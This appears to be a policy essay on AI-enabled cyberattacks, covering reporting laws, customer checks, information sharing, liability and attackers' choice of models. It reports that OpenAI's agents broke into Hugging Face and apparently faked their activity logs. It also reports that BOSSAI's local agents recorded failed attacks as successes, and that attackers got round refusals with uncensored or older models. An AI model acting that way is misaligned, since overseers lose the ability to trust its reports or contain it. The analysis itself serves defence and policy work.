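The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. It doesn't mention cyberattacks. A large theft of personal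 data might count as a breach of those rules, but a company could dispute this.

Companies can voluntarily sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to report a "serious cybersecurity breach", including a cyberattack, within five days of learning that their model was directly or indirectly involved. They must also report a breach if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model was involved. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm.

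Misuse by an unknown person fits this definition well. The Code doesn't require the signatory to name the attacker, and if some of the required information is missing, the signatory can record the gap and report the rest. It must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. It also agrees to check police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, so an outsider's discovery can start the reporting deadline.

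Suppose a security company finds the thief's server on 20 March and sends the session files to the Californian developer. If the developer has signed the Code and considers the breach serious, it must report by 25 March, 24 days after the parcel company discovered the theft. The Texan company trained no models, so the state laws don't apply to it, and the EU duty probably falls on whoever developed the model.

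| Rule | Who reports | What starts the clock | Time limit | Does it cover the parcel theft? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | Whoever is responsible for the personal data | Becoming aware of the breach | 72 hours | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of very large models | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of very large models | Determining that an incident occurred, or having a reasonable belief | 72 hours | No |
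| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of very large models | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | Knowing or reasonably suspecting that their model was involved | 5 days for a serious cyber breach | Probably, if the breach is serious enough |

The AI Act has separate reporting rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in courts or schools. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note that the EU has postponed its obligations for these systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. A thief's agent would rarely belong to this category. According to the law firm Freshfields, the EU's draft guidance also assumes that the user is known. If nobody knows where an incident occurred, the report goes to the country where the user has its business, so the rule doesn't help when the user is an unidentified thief.

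### Would these laws have covered the Hugging Face intrusion?

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the incident fell outside the law and that OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. But the Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the breach met the definition in any of the three state laws.

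The fourth kind of incident, deception of the developer, comes closest to covering this case. According to Mission Local, the research group METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The exception for tests might not apply, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive it. But a regulator would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, would have covered the incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

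A legal deadline would hardly have sped up OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI first had reason to connect its agents to the attack on 20 July and announced its responsibility on 21 July. If every rule in the table had applied from 20 July, New York's and Illinois's deadlines would have fallen on 23 July, the EU Code's on 25 July and California's on 4 August. Most of the delay came in the nine days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's first suspicion, which a deadline that starts with suspicion can't shorten.

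OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes its proposal that developers monitor models in training or evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. Fortune (2026) points out that OpenAI lobbied against the law in 2025, and that its new position could help it impress regulators and investors after the hack. The amendment would still fill a gap. It would apply to another case like Hugging Face but, as worded, not to the parcel theft, because the thief used a model already on sale.

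In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). They are not yet law. If California adds only loss-of-control incidents, the parcel theft would still not have to be reported, because the thief controlled the agent throughout.

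### Checking who the customers are

Neither California's nor New York's law requires a developer to verify its customers' identities, so each company decides how much to check. Companies usually ask for at least an email address, a phone number and a working payment card. A stricter provider might also ask for an identity document, a company registration or proof of a profession. In April 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document from organisations that wanted to use some of its advanced models through the API. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days.

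Providers may know little about their existing customers. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including those living in the United States, access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell which users were foreign, so it disabled the models for everybody. An address or a payment card may suggest where customers live, but it doesn't establish their nationality.

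Identity checks work best against operations that need many accounts. If each account needed its own document, the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba would have needed documents from about 3,500 people at its peak. A criminal market could supply them, but the operators would have to pay. The parcel thief needed only one key, and it belonged to architects who had honestly passed whatever checks the developer made. Verification would have led investigators to the architects in Leeds, but not to the thief.

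A resold account causes a similar problem, because the provider has verified the reseller but not the people who send the requests. The provider could require resellers to check their own customers. Honest resellers might comply, but those who use false identities and stolen keys would not.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would have had to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be useful for cyberattacks.

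The identity checks are based on an executive order that Donald Trump signed in January 2021. The reports on AI training were based on an order by Joe Biden, which Trump revoked in January 2025. The department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025, so US cloud companies have no general federal duty to verify who rents their machines. They still have to obey sanctions and export controls, which give them a reason to check some customers. The draft rule would not have applied to the London company in the example unless that company resold an American company's service.

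Checking everybody's identity would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. If a provider checked a million honest customers and the system wrongly rejected 1% of them, 10,000 people would lose access or have to appeal. A disproportionate number would be people without a passport, a registered company or a fixed address. Identity documents are also worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside contractor. A provider can reduce this risk by deleting the document after the check and keeping only the result, but investigators would then have less evidence.

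These drawbacks are a reason to use tiered access, with strict checks only for a model's most dangerous abilities. However, attackers have often got what they needed from ordinary models.

### How companies warn one another

The parcel thief used two providers, and neither has the full record. They can currently learn about each other's evidence in three main ways.

The first is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta, had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. The members don't publish most of what they exchange, so outsiders can't tell how well this works. xAI and Moonshot, whose models CyberCartel later used, were not members at the time.

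Companies also contact each other directly, as Microsoft did when it told OpenAI about SesameOp. This can be very fast when the sender knows whom to contact. But Straiker reportedly couldn't reach Moonshot about CyberCartel, and the Dutch parcel company wouldn't know which AI company to tell.

The third route is through government agencies, as with the FBI's public notice about ARTEX. The new reporting laws mostly send information to governments, not to other companies. California's law lets officials pass an incident report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It doesn't mention victims or other AI companies, and it exempts the reports from public records requests. The public will get only anonymised annual summaries, which start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Even if the developer had to report the parcel theft,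 the parcel company might never see the report.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* proposes a public body, an "Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange", to fill this gap. It would collect signals from AI providers, cloud companies and others about attacks by agents, and look for connections between them. Google can already do this internally because it has both the logs of its Gemini models and evidence from the break-ins it investigates. The exchange would make this possible across separate companies.

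In the example, the parcel company could give the exchange the internet address of the London server on 1 March. The cloud company could look up who had rented the server, and the Californian developer could check whether it had received requests from that address. If it had, the developer would find the architects' key and could revoke it that day instead of on 20 March. A match alone would be weak evidence, because several customers of a reseller may share an address. The exchange could also be the authorised body that requests canary searches.

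It would work only if victims came forward. The essay cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime is reported to law enforcement. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted thought better information sharing was very important but ranked it only sixth for cost-effectiveness, perhaps because they expected it to be hard to set up.

### Why they don't share more

Competition law makes companies nervous about agreeing with rivals on which customers to refuse. This worry seems somewhat exaggerated in the United States, where the competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems. A 2015 law exempted such sharing from federal antitrust rules. But that law lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it in November for less than three months, so a company that wants to build a permanent system can't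 rely on it.

Privacy is a better reason for caution. If the developer shared the architects' account details as a sign of malicious activity, other AI companies might refuse to serve a firm that was itself a victim. The 2015 law required companies to remove personal information that wasn't directly related to a threat. This is easy for a server address but much harder for a conversation, where the same passage may reveal both the attack and somebody's private life.

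Some secrecy is also legitimate. Police may not want a suspect to learn about an investigation, and a provider that explains how it recognised an attack may help the next attacker. AI companies can't see the classified intelligence that governments hold about foreign hackers, and Gekker and colleagues list sharing such intelligence with the companies as another priority.

Commercial interest affects what companies share, but the essay is a little too cynical in arguing that providers share findings only when it suits them. Anthropic has published cases in which its own model did most of an attacker's work. However, it also chose which cases to publish, and in some of them it accuses its competitors. A public exchange would be more useful if companies had to contribute certain signals, even unflattering ones.

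### Who is legally responsible?

The person who directed the agent is responsible for the parcel theft. Hacking laws generally make it a crime to enter a computer system intentionally and without permission, whether the intruder types the commands or has a model produce them. The difficulty is finding the thief and then getting a country to arrest them.

The architects committed no crime, because they neither knew about the attack nor intended it. They may still have to pay for the thief's use of the model, since providers' contracts commonly make customers responsible for activity on their accounts. The parcel company could argue that the architects were careless with the key. That case would be hard to win, because the thief's own decisions come between the lost key and the stolen records.

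The law is much less settled on whether the AI developer has to pay for any of the damage. In an ordinary negligence case, the parcel company would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The developer could argue that the thief would have succeeded with the other model alone. The best evidence about this would be in the developer's own logs, which the parcel company would probably need a court order to see.

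The New York law gives victims no new right to sue and lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible, but it leaves existing law in place. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would favour developers more. It would protect those that published a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for "critical harms", even harms caused by carelessness, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly.

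In the EU, new product liability rules will treat software as a product from 9 December 2026. A manufacturer will remain liable for a defect even if a criminal's actions contributed to the damage. But only individuals can claim, for harm such as injury or destroyed data, so the parcel company could not. Customers whose records the thief only copied probably couldn't either. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the AI Act contains relatively little about the malicious misuse of agents. They also argue that duties to disclose information don't solve the "many hands" problem, in which responsibility is divided among so many parties that no one clearly has it.

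If the thief worked for a government, that state might be responsible as well. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, a state is responsible for what a private group does on its instructions or under its direction or control. Anthropic calls GTG-1002 state-sponsored, but sponsorship could range from direct orders to occasional payments. A state that merely tolerates a group is harder to hold responsible. In 2015 a group of UN experts agreed that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful cyber operations, but this norm is voluntary, and governments disagree about whether international law already requires it.

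### Harm that nobody intended

Models run by OpenAI itself, not by a thief, broke into Hugging Face. The broadcaster KQED called it one of the first publicly disclosed cases of leading AI models autonomously attacking another company, and much of the press wrote that the models had "gone rogue". Woodward and Rogoyski object that this phrase shifts responsibility away from people. OpenAI chose to run the models with reduced safeguards and failed to isolate them properly. Woodward and Rogoyski say the models were told to find complex routes through a computer system and did so, and that OpenAI had set no boundaries it could reliably enforce.

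They are right about the most important decisions, all of which people made. But the models did more than follow instructions. Nobody told them to attack Hugging Face, and if METR is right that they falsified their own logs, they also made it harder for people to supervise them. An engineer who wants to prevent the next incident needs to understand the models' behaviour as well as the company's mistakes.

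A crime that requires intent is very hard to prove against anyone at OpenAI, since no employee seems to have wanted to enter Hugging Face's systems. Negligence doesn't require intent. A court could ask whether a reasonably careful company would have tested hacking agents with reduced safeguards in that environment, and whether it would have noticed their escape sooner. The court wouldn't have to decide whether the models had gone rogue to answer either question.

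## Will attackers keep using hosted models that leave logs?

Provider logs help investigators only when an attacker has used a model whose provider keeps them. Hosted models may continue to make AI-assisted attacks easier to investigate than ordinary ones, or that advantage may fade as attackers switch to models they run themselves. The advantage may also never have mattered much, because most attackers don't need the strongest models and defenders can catch them by other means.

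### Why logs could stay useful

Attackers who use a hosted model can, as GTG-1002 did, leave investigators a fuller record than attackers who work by hand. The record becomes more complete as they delegate more of the attack to the model. The provider also doesn't have to wait for a mistake such as an exposed server, because even a careful group has to send its requests to the provider.

Criminals have so far been reluctant to give up hosted models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) describes several criminal operations that relied on Claude Code for weeks, as well as large-scale theft of API keys for Anthropic, OpenAI and other providers. The market for stolen keys would be much smaller if a free model on a home computer worked as well.

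*Russian-speaking cybercriminals used SpaceX's Cursor AI tool to hack seven companies* (Satter, 2026) describes a ransomware gang called Aur0ra that used Cursor's agent in the spring of 2026. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was far from Anthropic's most capable model by the time the story came out. Eyal Sela of the security company Gambit thinks the agent probably made the gang 30 to 50% faster. This is one expert's rough estimate, but a speedup of that size would explain why the gang put up with a model that sometimes refused requests and whose provider might be keeping logs.

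### Why attackers might leave

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* predicts that attackers will probably move away from hosted models if any one of three things happens:

- Open-weight models become about as cost-effective. They needn't be as capable, because an attacker can let a weaker model run for longer or build a better scaffold around it.
- Safeguards become too strict for attackers to get their work done. The essay's example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released with very restrictive safeguards against hacking.
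- Most attacks turn out not to need the most capable models.

If this is right, a provider that tightens its safeguards also pushes some attackers towards models that nobody monitors. Those attackers may end up with less capable models, so this isn't necessarily a reason to loosen the safeguards.

### BOSSAI

On 4 November 2026, Acronis published its investigation of BOSSAI, the clearest case so far of an attacker who turned to local models because commercial ones refused to help. Acronis found the operation through what looked like a misconfigured development server. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports that the server held more than 90,000 files, including chat histories, attack tools, victims' data and about 9 GB of logs.

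Acronis concluded that one person in Taiwan was running 12 AI agents, nine of which were active in the period it examined. Some agents maintained servers or wrote code, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. Lagonsin (2026) explains in *Taiwan operator used 12 AI agents in cyber attacks* that the agents did not communicate directly. The operator manually passed results between them, often by pasting one agent's report into another agent.

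The operator targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, government services and military systems. Acronis confirmed far fewer breaches:

- In Taiwan, the operator found heart readings, ambulance video and patients' vital signs on an emergency care platform that didn't ask for a password. The agents also extracted case records from Taipei's emergency dispatch system.
- In Thailand, they identified 489 targets across 45 universities and took data from three universities.
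- In Mexico, they compiled about 206,800 residential phone records with names and addresses. This was mostly bulk collection of personal data, so the number says little about break-ins.

The commercial models would write code and set up servers, but they repeatedly refused to look for weaknesses or exploit them. Several asked for proof that the work was legal and refused when the operator didn't provide it. Chinese open-weight models also refused and lectured the operator on cyber law. Acronis doesn't know how the models would have responded to false proof, so the case is only moderate evidence that their safeguards are robust.

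The operator then relied on local models that had been modified not to refuse requests. These models were less capable, and the operator's hardware limited them further. The agents reported weaknesses that didn't exist, recorded failed attacks as successes and produced more material than one person could manage. In one testing tool, more than half of the findings rated high or critical were false. The operator had also told the agents not to ask questions, so when one agent came across a Honduran military machine and judged it to be outside its task, it dropped the machine without checking with the operator.

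BOSSAI therefore supports the prediction that strict safeguards drive attackers to local models, but it also shows that the move leads to mistakes and extra work. The commercial providers may still have useful records. An account that repeatedly asks for help with break-ins should be easier to notice than one whose requests all look like programming.

Using local models didn't keep the police from finding the suspects. UDN's *駭客入侵消防系統竊救護資訊 轉售殯葬業搶生意牟利* reports that the case began in September with an unlicensed undertaker, who allegedly told bereaved families that a public agency had sent him. Investigators compared unusual connection records with other digital evidence and concluded that he was working with hackers who called themselves "bossjy" and the "jy technical team". The hackers allegedly sold emergency call data to undertakers, who could then reach families before their competitors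 did. Investigators searched eight addresses on 12 and 13 November. A court ordered two suspects detained, and a third was released on bail.

According to UDN, two of the three suspects worked together and the third belonged to another group, which doesn't fit neatly with Acronis' account of a lone operator. Perhaps only one of them ran the agents, or several people shared the server in a way that looked like one person. No court has convicted anyone, and Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) notes that neither Acronis nor the police have shown that all three took part in the attacks abroad.

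### Which evidence would survive a move to local models?

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* identifies six sources of evidence about AI-enabled attacks. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of what would happen to each source if most attackers ran their own models.

| Source | What it can show | Main weakness | After a move to local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | How well a model performs set hacking tasks | Models soon solve even the hardest tests, and real targets have live defenders | Survives, because testers can download the same models |
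| Defensive testing | Whether AI can find weaknesses in real systems | Companies choose which results to publish | Survives |
| Public attack tools | The least that attackers can do | Skilled attackers may have better private tools | Survives while developers keep publishing |
| Criminal forums | What criminals want, buy and discuss | Many uninformed opinions and poor products; skilled groups share little | Survives, and might reveal the move early |
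| Forensics | What happened in a particular attack | Often can't establish whether or how the attacker used AI | Partly survives, since local models may leave logs on the attacker's machine |
| Provider logs | What the attacker asked for, step by step | Show only one provider's part of the work | Mostly lost, unless the attacker rents a hosted copy |

Some of the remaining sources of evidence could become less useful for other reasons. The developer of one public tool, HexStrike-AI, withheld parts of it for fear of helping attackers. Evidence from forums also goes out of date quickly. A study of criminals' conversations between January and July 2025 found that they were generally sceptical about using AI for cyberattacks, but that finding would be a poor guide to 2026.

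A bank can learn what kind of attack to expect from evaluations, defensive testing, public tools and forums, but these rarely help anyone work out who attacked it last week. Investigators need forensics or provider logs to do that. If the logs disappeared, they would depend almost entirely on forensics. The essay predicts that forensics will become harder as attackers fake the signs that investigators look for and as models get better at covering their tracks. It recommends more research on forensics for AI attacks and on *honeypots*, decoy systems that attract agents so that researchers can observe them. Honeypots work whether the agent's model is hosted or local.

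Even an attacker's own files may not identify the model. In TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the researcher Snorre Fagerland describes about two dozen exposed installations of Cairn, an open-source agent program. Somebody had used them to attack more than 1,200 websites and broken into over 100 in less than a month. Fagerland thought the attacker had probably combined Claude Code with a DeepSeek model, but found this very difficult to determine.

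### A hundred organisations for $8,000?

An attacker can also rent access to an open-weight model, which is often easier than running it. In September 2026, news outlets reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to attack up to 100 organisations in five days for about $8,000. Taralej's *Хакер използва AI, за да проникне в десетки организации за пет дни* attributes the story to Forbes, which drew on research by Gambit, and El Balad gives the same figures. Gambit's own report, by Sela (2026), in *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company*, supports only part of this:

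| Claim in the news | Gambit's report | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 organisations targeted | 105 attack projects, with at least 27 companies compromised | Roughly, if nearly every project had a different target |
| Five days | The projects started between 10 and 15 September, but the campaign dates back to July | Only for that wave of attacks |
| About $8,000 | $7,006 in the four weeks to 25 August, and probably $12,000 to $18,000 in total | No |
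| DeepSeek, Kimi and an older Claude | DeepSeek, GLM and Claude Opus 4.6 | Partly, since Gambit's list of models for the three main tools doesn't include Kimi |

The attacker had spent the $7,006 before the five days began. Gambit's estimate implies that the next three weeks cost another $5,000 to $11,000, or about $240 to $520 a day. At that rate, the attacks of 10 to 15 September cost between $1,200 and $3,100. The five-day attack was therefore probably cheaper than the news reports suggested, while the whole campaign was more expensive.

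The $25 in Gambit's headline is the average cost of a completed scan for weaknesses, based on 101 scans, and most scans presumably didn't lead to a break-in. Fagerland's estimate of $50 per successful break-in is a better guide to what a breach costs, although it comes from a different set of attacks and isn't based on a bill.

Gambit could examine only 48 of the 105 projects, because somebody had deleted the rest. It relied partly on the AI agents' own reports, though it checked a substantial part of their claims against stolen data and live websites. The evidence of theft is strong, since the attacker's server held at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies. Gambit doesn't link the campaign to any named group or country (Constantin, 2026, *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan*).

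The attacker reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many AI companies. OpenRouter therefore probably saw more of the campaign than any company behind the models. The attacker could have run the open-weight GLM and DeepSeek models privately, but renting them was presumably more convenient.

Refusals had a different effect here than in the BOSSAI case. When newer models refused to direct the campaign, the attacker went back to Claude Opus 4.6, an older hosted model, and typed 1,951 prompts into the agent program it ran. A provider that offers older models can therefore keep seeing what an attacker does, but those models give the attacker help that newer ones would refuse. Gambit reconstructed the campaign from the attacker's own server, though several companies may have had logs of it.

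### The case for ordinary defence

Exposed files have revealed many attacks in which the attackers used hosted models. Aur0ra's chat sessions came to light because the gang left a server open. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* describes a campaign against government and financial systems in four countries, which researchers discovered through an open directory in June 2026. Cisco Talos' *UAT-10147* describes another open directory, with a list of about 170,000 web addresses to attack. TechRadar's *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* reports that researchers recovered the working directory of a novice who had broken into 14 organisations. Its logs revealed the attacker's identity and location in Ethiopia.

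This pattern partly reflects who publishes the reports. Security companies can search the internet for exposed servers but can't search Anthropic's logs, so their reports will tend to feature exposed servers even if providers detect just as many attacks. These searches also find only careless attackers.

A better argument for ordinary defence is that victims can notice an attack without knowing anything about the model behind it. In July 2026, a system of AI agents attacked Taiwanese government infrastructure, apparently with little human direction. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), Taiwan's digital ministry says its own monitoring units were the first to spot the unusual activity.

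Defenders can also remove the weaknesses that any attacker would use. The emergency care platform in the BOSSAI case exposed medical data without requiring a password, so an attacker hardly needed a good model to read it. Requiring a login would have helped whether the attacker used a local model, a hosted model or no model. But a hospital that keeps an attacker out protects only itself. If the attacker uses a hosted model, the provider may be able to interrupt attacks on other targets too.

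### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged behind the most capable models by about three months on average, on an index combining many benchmarks. The lag may well have changed in the year since, and a general index doesn't measure hacking ability. The lag also depends on the task. On Brown and colleagues' hacking exercises, for example, the open-weight GLM-5 did so well alone that a hosted model could add little.

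On more difficult tasks, a small lag can be the difference between failure and success. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported the results of its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of successful runs, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs:

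| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models had to gain administrator control of the network's research section without human help. The institute had not planted a route for them to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed.

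But the institute had turned off the models' safeguards. Automated protection software was running, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into machines on the edge of the network. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said the test network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

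The published results cover only OpenAI's models, so they don't show whether an open-weight model could do the same. If open-weight models are only a few months behind on this kind of task, someone may be able to run a model with these abilities privately in 2027. Until then, attackers would probably have to get past a provider's safeguards and monitoring to use one.

### How an attacker chooses a model

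The gap in ability, the price and the strictness of safeguards all affect how much an attacker has to spend for each successful break-in. A simple way to combine them is

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ (share of attempts the model helps with × success rate when it helps)

Suppose an attempt costs $40 with a strong hosted model and $10 with a local one that never refuses. Against an easy target, the hosted model succeeds 60% of the time when it helps and the local model succeeds 20% of the time. Against a hard target, the rates are 30% and 0.5%. These numbers are invented, but they show how the three factors interact:

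| Target | Hosted model helps with 90% of attempts | Hosted model helps with 10% | Hosted model helps with 1% | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | $74 | $667 | $6,667 | $50 |
| Hard | $148 | $1,333 | $13,333 | $2,000 |

Against the easy target, the attacker does best with the local model, which is cheap and good enough, even if the hosted model almost always helps. Against the hard target, the attacker would stay with the hosted model even if it refused nine times out of ten. If it refused 99 times out of 100, the attacker would switch to the local model, and the provider's logs would no longer record the attacks. But each success would then cost $2,000, compared with $148 when the hosted model was lenient, so the safeguards would still make the attacks much more expensive.

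If the gap narrowed and the local model succeeded against hard targets 10% of the time, its cost per success would fall to $100. The attacker would then prefer the local model no matter how lenient the hosted model was.

The formula treats a refused attempt as if it cost as much as a full one, so it somewhat overstates how much strict safeguards add to an attacker's costs. It also leaves out the attacker's own time. If sorting out a local model's false findings took $20 worth of work per attempt, a success against the easy target would cost $150 instead of $50, and the lenient hosted model would be cheaper. The operator of BOSSAI had this problem with false findings.

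Price also matters when attackers choose between open-weight models. Research covered by CybersecAsia finds that hackers prefer DeepSeek because it performs well, costs little and is easy to customise. The more capable Kimi K3 is too expensive for them to use widely.

Some companies now host models that don't refuse requests. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes one that offers modified versions of open-weight models such as GLM-5.3 through a website or an API. Its co-founder says the service is meant to help defenders imitate attackers. The company could keep logs and hand them to the police, but its business is to answer requests that other providers would treat as warning signs. If attackers moved to services like this, their requests would still pass through a company's servers, but that company might not be looking for misuse.

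The formula also leaves out the risk of arrest. Little evidence suggests that fear of logs has driven attackers' choices so far. BOSSAI's operator turned to local models because of refusals, then kept gigabytes of logs on a misconfigured server. The attacker in Gambit's case used a single OpenRouter account for weeks. Attackers' choices could change quickly if provider logs began to lead to many arrests, which would give them a reason to avoid hosted models even when those models were cheaper and better and did not refuse their requests.
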